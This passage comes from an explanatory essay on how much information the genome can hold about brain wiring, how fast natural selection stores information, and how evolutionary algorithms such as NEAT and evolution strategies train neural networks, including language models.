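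Yudkowsky had made a more general complaint in the essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. It describes the plans to evolve AI with enormous computing power and to copy a brain part by part as ways for people to convince themselves that they can build intelligence without understanding it. This seems a fair account of why the plans are attractive, and Hillis had called a similar idea seductive. But it doesn't show that they would fail, since natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding.

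Marius Hobbhahn's objection is more damaging to the plan, even though it suggests that AI is closer. He argued that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the anchor deserves only about 3% of the weight in a forecast, not the 10% Cotra gave it. He expects engineers to need far less computation than evolution did because they have better methods, such as gradient descent. If he is right, the 10⁴¹ operations matter little for AI in general but remain a serious obstacle to evolving it.

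## How much the genome can specify of the brain's wiring

How much computation a search needs depends partly on how much it has to find. The size of the human genome gives a rough measure, because nearly everything natural selection has stored about how to build a brain passes from parent to child in the genome. If the genome is small, a builder might need to find only a small set of instructions, but people who agree about its size have disagreed sharply about whether this follows.

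### Comparing the genome with the wiring

DNA is a chain of units called base pairs, and each unit can take one of four forms. Choosing among four possibilities takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits

or about 775 megabytes.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) estimated its length from the number of bits it takes to name the neuron at the receiving end of each synapse. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. At the low end, the list takes

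10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

and at the high end it takes ten times as many. The list is therefore between 600,000 and 6 million times too long for the genome. Zador, who used the low figure, put the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which rounds it up slightly. Even if DNA did nothing except describe the brain, it would have only one bit for every 16 neurons.

The list can be shortened because the order of a neuron's partners doesn't matter and most partners are close by. If each neuron's 1,000 partners come from the nearest million cells, each synapse takes about 11 bits instead of 37. The list is still 180,000 times too long for the genome, even without connection strengths. Zador thought the strengths would take only a few more bits per synapse, because synapses are too noisy for exact strengths to matter much.

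The gap widens if we count only the functional part of the genome. Much of the human genome takes part in some biochemical process, but that doesn't mean selection has shaped it, as Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) pointed out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They expect the genome to contain far less information than it could hold. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that selection preserves roughly a tenth of the sequence, and only about 1.5% codes for proteins.

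| Part of the genome counted | Capacity | Shortfall with 10¹⁴ synapses | Shortfall with 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.2 × 10⁹ bits (775 megabytes) | 600,000 times | 6 million times |
| The tenth that selection seems to preserve | 6.2 × 10⁸ bits (78 megabytes) | 6 million times | 60 million times |
| The 1.5% that codes for proteins | 9.3 × 10⁷ bits (12 megabytes) | 40 million times | 400 million times |

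All three rows overestimate how much DNA is available to specify the brain's wiring, since the same DNA also has to build the liver and the immune system. But the choice of row makes little difference to the argument, because even the whole genome is much too small to specify all of the wiring.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to list all its neural connections. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying one neuron out of 302 takes about 8.2 bits, so listing the target neuron of every synapse takes about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. The worm's genome has around 100 million base pairs, enough to hold about 3,500 copies of that list. Zador noted that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, and that a genome like theirs could act as a lookup table. These figures show only that the list would fit. The worm's neurons still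 have to grow towards their partners, as neurons do in any animal.

### Rules instead of a list

Zador inferred that a mammal's genome must contain rules for wiring a brain during development. A rule can be much shorter than the network it produces. For example, one rule, that every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, can wire a simple grid of any size. Real brains seem to repeat the same small circuits many times, which saves space in the genome.

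He also argued that animals are born with much of their ability. This doesn't follow from the genome's small size, because a learning rule would also fit in a small genome and experience could supply the rest. The evidence has to come from behaviour, and there is a good deal of it. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

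Children learn to recognise objects with very little explicit teaching. Engineers used more than 10 million answered questions to train one artificial system to answer questions about images. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to collect as many. Some researchers think children must have a powerful, undiscovered way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador doubted that this could be the whole explanation, since many animals function well after far less experience than a human infant gets.

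Inborn ability has an evolutionary advantage over learned ability. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and another starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If nothing else differs, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to better performance in the end, or when the surroundings change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

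Innate wiring and learning often work together. Rats have cells in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside its nest, so the tendency to make maps seems to be inborn, while the content of each map comes from experience. Zador described this arrangement as a scaffold and suggested that language may depend on a similar one. On his account, evolution is an outer loop that improves the scaffold over generations, and learning is an inner loop that fills it in during one life. Training an artificial network from random connection strengths has to do the work of both loops, so he thought it could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as "supervised learning".

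This account is encouraging for someone who wants to evolve a brain, because it means that evolution searched for compact rules rather than individual connections. But the wiring rules an anatomist can write down, such as that one class of neuron connects densely to another, only summarise what the genome's rules produced. The genome's rules somehow also include the difference between two species' burrows, which no table of connection densities would show.

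Zador suspected that the bottleneck is useful as well as unavoidable. Instructions that must fit into a small space tend to be general, which makes them more likely to work in new situations. He pointed out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been much larger. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences that hold little information. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops the same idea by treating the genome as a compressed version of the brain's connection strengths that loses some detail, and proposes an algorithm that imitates this compression.

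### How general is the cortex?

The rules must contain more if different parts of the brain need different circuits. The cortex looks surprisingly uniform, since most of it has six layers with similar kinds of cell in each. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision only because the eyes are connected to it. Zador took the idea seriously because the areas for vision and hearing are wired in much the same way, though some details differ. If Mountcastle was right, evolution needed to find only one good cortical circuit and repeat it.

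In the best-known experiments in favour of this view, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. Many cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and formed a similar but less orderly map. In a later experiment, the team rewired only one side of the brain. They taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, using lights that only the normal side processed. When they then showed a light that only the rewired side processed, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light.

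Studies of blind people provide similar evidence without surgery. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age became active when they read Braille. The activity might have been a by-product of reading, so Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses the following year. The readers made more mistakes, which suggests that they were using their visual cortex to read.

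Other findings show that chemical signals start to lay out the areas of the cortex before the animal has any experience. Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove altered the source of a single growth factor in the cortex of mouse embryos, which shifted the region that later represents the whiskers and, in some animals, produced a partial second copy. The cells also vary much more than the layers suggest. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* includes a remark that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, connected by "elaborate wiring rules we only discern darkly".

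The evidence is mixed on whether the genome specifies the brain's wiring for faces. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and Zador cited monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces when they first saw them. Adults who lose one particular area of the cortex have permanent trouble with faces, so other areas can't fully take over. Yet when Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces, the animals did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to them. The genome may therefore specify something coarser than a face detector, such as a rough map of the visual field and a tendency to look at certain shapes.

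Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed the classic cases of rewiring in 2023, including the ferrets and the blind readers, and concluded that researchers had overstated them. They argued that training and injury bring out abilities a brain region already had, rather than giving it entirely new ones. This seems reasonable for the Braille results, but is harder to apply to the ferrets, whose auditory cortex had a map of visual angles.

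The ferret experiments give some support to Bostrom's hope that a simple initial architecture would be enough. But a builder would also need the layout of the areas, their connections to the senses and to older parts of the brain, and whatever directs an infant's attention to the right things. All this might still fit in a small specification, since it fits in the genome. The experiments also start with a working mammalian cortex, so they can't show how hard it is to find the common circuit.

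### Kurzweil and Myers on the size of a brain's design

In August 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than people think. He put the genome at 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Because it is full of repeated sequences, he thought lossless compression could reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He said about half of that concerned the brain, and that 25 million bytes comes to roughly a million lines of code.

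Kurzweil's compression step is doubtful, because the best lossless programs shrink a single human genome by only about a fifth. His figure of 50 megabytes makes more sense as a guess about how much of the genome matters, and it is not far from the 78 megabytes that selection seems to preserve.

PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, had a more basic objection. He argued that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and not the design of a brain. The design emerges as billions of cells use those tools and respond to each other and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein that is active in the brain and only 184 amino acids long. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, it would account for about a dozen bytes, but biologists had to discover what it does by experiment, because its effects depend on how it interacts with several other proteins.

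Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from DNA. He meant only that the genome limits how complex that design can be, and this was one of his several arguments. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) therefore sets aside the question of method, since both men agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain by reading a genome. They still disagreed about the limit. Kurzweil added that the brain is highly repetitive. By his count, the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

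Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejected the limit itself. He compared the genome to a seed that starts a process, which then takes in more and more information from elsewhere. He argued that you can't judge how complex the result will be by measuring the seed, just as you can't judge how much information it took to create the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but wrote that each of its pyramidal neurons (the large cells that carry most of its output) is unique in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify.

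Myers is right about the adult brain, which contains years of experience that didn't come from the genome. His comparison with a processor works less well for the inherited design, because programmers write a processor's operating system and load it from outside, and an embryo has no equivalent source. Anything in an embryo's brain that it didn't inherit must come from the womb, the early activity of its senses, or chance.

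The differences between pyramidal neurons are a good test of the dispute. If they come from chance, a builder can produce equally good ones with a random number generator and needs to know only how much variation to allow. If they come from experience, the builder needs a learning rule and suitable experience. Neither case requires a longer specification than evolution used, unless the aim is to copy a particular person's brain. Myers also mentioned that aim, and his objection to it is decisive.

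So Kurzweil's limit holds only for the inherited part of the design. It provides little support for his forecast that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, because nobody has the million lines of code, and a program of that length can still be impossible to read.

### Why a description needs something to read it

The limit has another weakness, because how short a description can be depends on what the system reading it already contains. A command of a few letters can make a computer print an encyclopedia, but only if the computer already stores the text.

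Mathematicians handle this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a given machine produce a given result. The length depends on the machine, but only up to a point. Any program written for machine B will run on machine A if someone first gives A a simulator of B. If K stands for the length of the shortest program, then for any result x,

K on machine A ≤ K on machine B + c

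where c is the length of the simulator. The genome is a program for an unusual machine B, which consists of a fertilised egg with its proteins and membranes, inside a mother's body. The builder's machine A is a computer. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are a limit on what the computer needs only after adding c, the length of a program that imitates cells well enough for the genome to work.

Nobody knows how large c is. It may not be enormous, because the laws of physics can be written down briefly and the mother's body grew from a similar genome. But a short simulator may take an impossible amount of computing to run. One that started from physics would have to follow every molecule in an embryo through months of development. When Kurzweil and Myers argued, biologists could not predict the shapes of most single proteins. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold now can, but they don't predict what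 thousands of kinds of protein do together in a growing brain.

A builder could avoid simulating cells by writing new instructions that suit a computer. Those instructions might be shorter than the genome or much longer. The genome's length doesn't show which, because evolution produced instructions that are short when cells carry them out. Much of how the brain's components function also depends on the cell's machinery rather than on any wiring rule. For a neuron's ion channels, for example, the genome specifies the protein sequence, and chemistry turns that sequence into a working channel.

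In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger makes the stronger claim that the genome contains no description of the finished brain, even in compressed form, and that the only way to get from genome to brain is to run the process of growth. Each stage creates the conditions for the next. For example, a growing nerve fibre meets certain cells because earlier cells have already moved into place, and the meeting changes how the fibre responds to later signals.

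Hiesinger illustrates this with Rule 110, a simple procedure for colouring rows of squares black or white. The colour of each square depends on the colours of the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. There are eight possible patterns of three squares, so eight bits are enough to state the whole rule. Yet Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. It follows that there is no general way to predict a distant row without working through the rows in between.

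If brains are like this, nobody can tell what a change to the genome will do to a circuit without growing the circuit. This partly favours evolutionary search, because selection works without such predictions, whereas an engineer would need them to design the genome directly. But it also makes the search computationally demanding, since every candidate has to be grown before it can be scored.

Hiesinger's argument relies on an analogy, and the proof about Rule 110 doesn't carry over to brains. Development is predictable in some respects, as the mouse experiments with growth factors show, and natural selection tends to favour embryos that reach the same result despite small disturbances. A builder also doesn't need to reproduce a real brain, and can use a process other than growth, such as training, if it produces wiring that works equally well. Hiesinger's argument does rule out reading the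 brain's circuits from its genome as if from a blueprint.

### Why a short specification can be hard to find

Suppose a specification for an intelligent network exists and is only 1,000 bits long, hundreds of thousands of times shorter than the part of the genome that selection preserves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10³⁰¹. If a computer could test one string per operation, the 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's estimate for all of animal evolution would be enough to test every string only up to a length of 136 bits.

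One of Zador's examples of a short rule is in effect an instruction to find the best possible Go-playing network, given only the rules of the game. This describes a very capable network in one sentence, but it would be nearly useless to a builder because it includes no method for finding that network, which is the difficult part.

Searches succeed when partly correct answers score better than wrong ones. If each of the 1,000 bits contributes separately to the score, a computer can flip them one at a time, keep the flips that help, and finish after about 1,000 tests. If only the complete string scores at all, the computer will have to test about half of the 10³⁰¹ possibilities on average. Real genomes fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows how close the instructions for a brain are to either one. Natural selection evidently had a path of useful intermediate steps, since it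 produced our brains, but the observation selection effect limits what this shows about how common such paths are.

Growth makes these paths harder to predict, because a small change to a rule that applies early in development can alter millions of connections at once, for better or worse. *Complex computation from developmental priors* calls development's ability to turn a genome into circuits suited to particular tasks "uncanny", and notes that attempts to repeat evolution's success with neuroevolution have not produced a systematic way to discover powerful architectures.

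### How fast selection can store information

When a path does exist, the speed of the search depends on how much information selection can put into a genome in each generation. Biologists have tried to calculate this since the 1960s. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky illustrated one version of the calculation with a family of two parents and 16 children. If the population stays the same size, on average only two of the children reproduce. Going from 16 children to two means halving the number three times, which amounts to three bits of selection per generation.

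Mutation also keeps damaging what selection has already stored. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* describes how Yudkowsky used this to derive a limit on the size of the useful genome. In mammals, each base has about a one in 10⁸ chance of being miscopied per generation, and the biologist Robert Worden had calculated that selection supplies roughly one bit of information per generation. If removing one harmful mutation takes about one bit of selection, a mammal can protect at most about 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes. Kurzweil reached the same figure by a different method.

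The physicist David MacKay disagreed with limits of this kind because they leave out most of the effect of sexual reproduction. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the whole population gains at most about one bit per generation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also mix their genomes.

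The square root comes from the way random variation adds up. When each of G positions is about equally likely to be good or bad, the number of good ones varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about √G/2. Keeping the better half of the individuals raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, and mixing their genes through sex then creates fresh variation for the next round. Sex also lets one descendant inherit different useful mutations from two individuals. Without it, the two lineages compete, and one of the mutations is usually lost when its lineage dies out.

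Filling a genome with 6.2 × 10⁸ useful bits would take about 620 million generations at one bit per generation, but only tens of thousands at MacKay's rate of √G, or about 25,000 bits per generation. Our line separated from that of chimpanzees roughly 300,000 generations ago, so at the slower rate selection could have added only about 300,000 bits since then, or 37 kilobytes. That would leave little room for anything distinctively human. MacKay's rate removes that restriction.

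MacKay's result assumes that every position contributes to fitness independently, which is not true of any real organism. The assumption is especially doubtful for genes that guide how a brain grows, where the effect of one change depends on many others. His √G is best taken as what sex can achieve under ideal conditions.

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit that doesn't need this assumption. They defined the information in a genome by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes, compared with evolution by mutation and chance alone. If selection fixes n positions in the DNA completely, this comes to 2n bits. But selection can also store one bit by slightly shifting the odds at many positions. They showed that

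information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

Population size makes this limit much looser than the older ones. Weak selection can store up to N bits for each unit of C, while the strongest selection stores only one. Hledík and colleagues explained that Worden and others had reached much stricter limits because they left out the role of chance in finite populations. The strength of selection also affects how much information can be protected against mutation. With strong selection, one unit of C protects about 0.7/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate. At one error in 10⁸ this gives 70 million bits, fairly close to Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte ceiling. With weak selection it protects up to N/μ bits if mutations are rare,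 which for a population of 10,000 is more than the human genome can hold. Yudkowsky's ceiling is therefore not a real limit on the genome, and he later added that simulations had failed to match it.

The same formula gives a minimum number of tests for an artificial search. A population of N candidates needs N tests per generation, so each test adds at most k × C bits. If only the better half of the candidates reproduce, and do so equally, C is 1 and each test adds at most two bits. Finding 6.2 × 10⁸ bits would then take at least 310 million tests. If each test runs a network of 100 billion extremely simple neurons for one simulated year, 310 million of these tests would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is hundreds of trillions of times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's factors give for replaying evolution with the same neurons.

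This is only a minimum. A search gets close to it only if nearly every comparison between candidates reveals something new about the specification, and no one has a fitness function for intelligence that makes comparisons so informative. The calculation also assumes that the builder's instructions are about as long as the useful part of the genome and that running them doesn't require simulating cells. Harsher selection raises C, and so raises the most a single test can add. But Hledík and colleagues warned that beyond some point it reduces long-term progress, because the population loses the variety that later generations need.

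## Evolutionary search over network weights and structure

Researchers have evolved neural networks on computers since the 1980s, so there is experimental evidence, as well as theoretical estimates, of what such a search requires. Most of their experiments use either a genetic algorithm, which breeds new networks from the best performers, or an evolution strategy, which repeatedly adjusts a single network towards its best-scoring random variations. Both usually keep the network's structure fixed. NEAT, a genetic algorithm with several additions, also lets the structure grow.

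### Breeding connection strengths

Kenneth Stanley, one of NEAT's two inventors, explains the basic method in O'Reilly's *Neuroevolution* with the example of a simulated robot that has to walk. The experimenter first decides which artificial neurons connect to which. The genetic algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Make 100 networks with that structure and give each one random connection strengths.
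2. Let each network control the robot in turn, and score it by how far the robot gets.
3. Keep the best scorers as parents and discard the rest.
4. Make 100 offspring by copying the parents and slightly changing some of their connection strengths at random.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a network walks well enough.

Nearly all the first networks make the robot flail, but the method can work as long as some make it flail slightly less than others. The genome is a direct encoding. Connection strengths stay fixed while a network controls the robot, so the network doesn't learn and all the improvement comes from breeding.

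Step 4 can also mix the genomes of two parents, but this often goes wrong. Suppose one network has three neurons between its inputs and its output, which do jobs A, B and C in that order, and another has the same neurons in the order C, B, A. The two networks behave identically, but a child that takes its first two neurons from the first parent and its third from the second gets A, B and A, so it can't do job C. Ten such neurons can appear in more than 3.6 million different orders. In estimating how much sex speeds up evolution, MacKay assumed that each position in the genome means the same thing in both parents, which isn't true here.

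### Growing the structure with NEAT

A network with a fixed structure cannot grow, whereas brains became much larger in many animal lineages. By the 1990s several algorithms could add neurons and connections, but Stanley noticed that new structures tended to die out too early. Adding a neuron usually lowers a network's score at first, even if the neuron would be useful after many generations of adjustment. In 2002 he and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which deals with this problem and the problem of combining parent networks.

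NEAT starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Each gene describes one connection and carries an innovation number, which shows when that connection first appeared in the population. A mutation can change a connection's strength, add a connection, or insert a neuron into an existing connection. To insert a neuron, NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the neuron has a strength of 1 and the connection out of it has the old strength, so the network's behaviour changes as little as possible.

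Suppose every network starts with gene 1, which connects the first input to the output, and gene 2, which connects the second input to the output. One family inserts a neuron into the first connection, which creates genes 3 and 4. Another family inserts a neuron into the second, which creates genes 5 and 6. When NEAT crosses a network from each family, it lines up their genes by number. Both parents have genes 1 and 2, so the child inherits each of these from either parent at random. Genes 3 to 6 each appear in only one parent, and the child inherits those of the higher-scoring parent. NEAT thus matches neurons by ancestry, without any information about what they do.

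To protect new structures, NEAT sorts the population into species. With the settings Stanley and Miikkulainen used, the distance between two networks is

distance = U/N + c × W

where U is the number of genes that only one of them has, N is the number of genes in the larger genome, W is the average difference in strength between the genes they share, and c sets how much that difference counts. Networks that are close enough belong to the same species, and each species gets offspring in proportion to its average score. If 98 networks of an old design score 10 each and two of a new design score 6 each, the new species gets 6/16 of the next generation, or about 37 places out of 100. If all the networks had competed directly, the new design would probably have disappeared.

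Stanley and Miikkulainen tested these features on a cart that had to balance two poles at once. The full version of NEAT took about 3,600 trials on average and always succeeded. Without species it took about 25,600 and failed in a quarter of runs, and without growth it took about 30,000 and failed in four runs out of five. In a harder version of the task, the network couldn't sense how fast the cart and poles were moving. NEAT solved it in about 33,000 trials, compared with about 169,000 for the best earlier evolutionary method they tested. These results show that the features work, but they compare evolutionary methods only with each other, on networks of a few neurons.

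Stanley thought the direct encoding was NEAT's main limitation. A network as large as the human brain would need 100 trillion genes and about as many mutations to add them. At one new connection per second, this would take about three million years, and the search would have to test a new generation every second. Because of this limitation, he and others turned to developmental encodings.

### Evolution strategies

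An evolution strategy doesn't keep a population of parents. It tries random variations of one network, scores them, and changes the network by an average of the variations in which the higher scorers count for more:

g = (1/(n·s)) Σ F(θ + s·εᵢ)·εᵢ

Here θ (theta) is the list of all the network's connection strengths. Each εᵢ (epsilon) is a list of random numbers of the same length, usually drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s sets the size of the variations. F is the fitness function, n is the number of variations, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. The result, g, is an estimate of how the score would change with each connection strength. The program then replaces θ with θ + α·g, where α (alpha) is the step size, and draws new variations.

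Suppose a network has only two connection strengths, a and b, and its score is

F(a, b) = −(a − 3)² − (b − 1)²

The best score is 0, at a = 3 and b = 1. The program doesn't have this formula and can only get the score for particular settings. It starts at a = 1 and b = 2, where the score is −5, and tries four variations with s = 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses whole numbers in opposite pairs instead of random numbers.

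| ε | Settings tried (a, b) | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.5, 2.5) | −4.5 | (−4.5, −4.5) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.5, 1.5) | −6.5 | (6.5, 6.5) |
| (0, −1) | (1, 1.5) | −4.25 | (0, 4.25) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2.5) | −6.25 | (0, −6.25) |

The last column adds up to (2, 0). Dividing by n·s = 4 × 0.5 = 2 gives g = (1, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the new settings are a = 1.5 and b = 2, and the score rises from −5 to −3.25.

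The true slopes at the starting point are 4 for a and −2 for b, so the estimate correctly pointed towards a higher a but not towards a lower b, and its direction was off by about 27 degrees. A step of the same length in the right direction would have raised the score to about −3.0. Gradient descent would find both slopes exactly in a single calculation, but it needs the formula for F.

Unlike ordinary breeding, the evolution strategy estimates how each part of the network should change, though it never works backwards through the network. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved that for very large networks and small enough variations, the average update becomes the same as the gradient. The strategy is then a noisy form of gradient descent. With larger variations it differs more from gradient descent, because it favours settings whose neighbours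 also score well. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues evolved a network with nearly 167,000 connection strengths, and it tolerated random damage better than one they had trained with an ordinary estimate of the gradient.

### Why the cost rises with the number of parameters

Each trial in an evolutionary search runs the network and produces one score, however large the network is. Gradient descent uses backpropagation, which finds the slope for every connection strength with roughly as much computing as running the network three times. For a network with a million connection strengths, that gives a million useful numbers.

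Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how inaccurate an evolution strategy's estimate is when the variations are small enough for the score to change in a straight line:

average squared error of g = (d + 1)/n × (squared length of the true gradient)

where d is the number of connection strengths and n is now the number of random directions, each tried both forwards and backwards. The error grows with d because one trial measures the slope along only one line. The estimate then changes all d strengths in proportion to that line's random numbers, and nearly all of those changes are noise.

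A test of the theory used blocks of 256 connection strengths inside a small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of text. With 8,192 random directions, the average estimate's alignment with the true gradient was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula predicts the same figure, but reaching this precision took 16,384 trials for only 256 strengths.

Using fewer directions per update doesn't solve the problem. If the score curves equally in every direction, an update that uses n directions to adjust d strengths makes at most about n/(n + d + 1) as much progress as an exact gradient step. For 30 directions and a million strengths, that is about 30 millionths, so the search needs over 30,000 updates to match one gradient step. It would need about a million directions in total, however it divided them among updates.

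This calculation assumes that every connection strength matters. If the score depends on only k of them, or on k combinations of them, the estimate still contains noise about the others, but that noise doesn't affect the score. The share of progress becomes n/(n + k + 1). If k is 200, 30 directions give about 13% of the progress of a gradient step, whether the network has a million strengths or a billion. People call k the effective dimension of the problem. An evolution strategy can therefore be practical for a huge network if the task requires changes in only a few directions.

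### Games, simulated robots and image classifiers

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could compete with gradient descent on networks of the size then common in game-playing research. They started from random connection strengths and compared their results with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, usually by gradient descent. On 51 Atari games, the evolution strategy did better than A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 23 and worse on 28. It used three to ten times as much game experience but finished in an hour on 720 processors, whereas A3C took a day. With 1,440 processors, it trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk in ten minutes.

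The method was fast because the processors had to exchange very little data. If every processor can recreate the others' random numbers, they need to exchange only the scores. Each trial produces just one number, which makes the method wasteful but also easy to spread across many machines. Later accounts disagree about how many variations it tried per update. Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population at 1,440, while Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, put it at 10,000.

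Later that year Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber evolved networks with over four million connection strengths to play 13 Atari games. They used a plain genetic algorithm that copied and mutated the best networks without mixing parents. It did about as well overall as A3C, the evolution strategy and DQN, another reinforcement learning method. It was much worse at making the humanoid walk, taking about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy. Such and colleagues also generated random networks and kept the best, which beat DQN on three of the 13 games. Some of the games seem to have many easy solutions, which is a good reason not to read too much into the Atari results.

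Image recognition is a harder test for evolution because gradient descent works very well on it. Xingwen Zhang and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a network with about three million connection strengths to read handwritten digits. They found that the strategy could come close to ordinary gradient descent if the population was large enough.

The best-known evolved image classifiers used evolution only for the structure. In 2017, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google started with a population of 1,000 very simple networks and let mutations add layers and connections. The best network correctly labelled 94.6% of a standard set of small photographs, close to the best hand-designed networks. In a follow-up, they compared evolution with random search and with a reinforcement learning program that proposed structures, letting each try 20,000 candidates. Evolution found good structures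 fastest, and both evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search. Gradient descent set the connection strengths of every candidate before it was scored. These experiments are evidence that selection can find good structures when another method does the learning, which is similar to Zador's description of evolution as an outer loop around learning.

### Language models with billions of connection strengths

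Qiu and colleagues applied an evolution strategy to all the connection strengths of seven language models, which had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion strengths each. Each update used only 30 variations of a model's strengths. The models had already learned from enormous amounts of text by gradient descent, and the evolution strategy only had to improve them at one task, a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, a player given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and asked to make 950 can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

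Evolutionary search raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 points for two standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same number of training examples. One of those was GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each question and gradient descent makes the better answers more likely. With 30 directions and 7 billion connection strengths, the evolutionary search's estimated update is almost exactly at right angles to the true gradient, so it should have failed if every connection strength mattered equally.

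Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the models, again with 30 variations per update. They added three sets of maths problems, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. They wrote that the evolution strategy stayed within three or four points of GRPO, but their own figures include a gap of 22 points on Countdown. The two studies' Countdown results suggest where they differ:

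| Model and method | Accuracy in Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy in Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion: evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama, 1 billion: GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion: evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion: GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |

For the Llama model, the evolution strategy was about equally accurate in both studies, but GRPO was more than twice as accurate in the second. For the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the second study, GRPO by a much larger margin. The studies measured accuracy slightly differently. Even so, much of the evolution strategy's original advantage probably came from a weak GRPO result, although Qiu and colleagues searched for good GRPO settings for each model.

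*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation and found them more evenly matched. GRPO did better when the model had one attempt at a question, and the evolution strategy did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and only one had to be right. For the largest model, with 7 billion connection strengths, the evolution strategy slightly lowered average accuracy on a single attempt, from 60.1% before training to 59.6%. Across these studies, evolution strategies look competitive with GRPO for this kind of adjustment, but not generally better.

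#### Why such small populations work

Qiu and colleagues suggested that 30 variations might be enough because trained language models have a low effective dimension. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found independent evidence for this in 2021. They adjusted a trained language model with hundreds of millions of strengths by changing only 200 numbers, each of which controlled a random combination of strengths. On one task, this achieved 90% of the performance they got by adjusting every strength. They also found that the effective dimension falls as a model is trained on more text, and that larger models tend to have a lower one after training.

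Ba and colleagues found a similar effect of model size. Reducing the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training score by 3.5 points for a model with 0.5 billion connection strengths, but by only 0.3 points for one with 3 billion. They also found that keeping just 7 to 22% of the small changes an evolution strategy had made preserved nearly all the improvement. This is weaker evidence for a low effective dimension, because in a model with billions of connection strengths, that is still hundreds of millions of changes.

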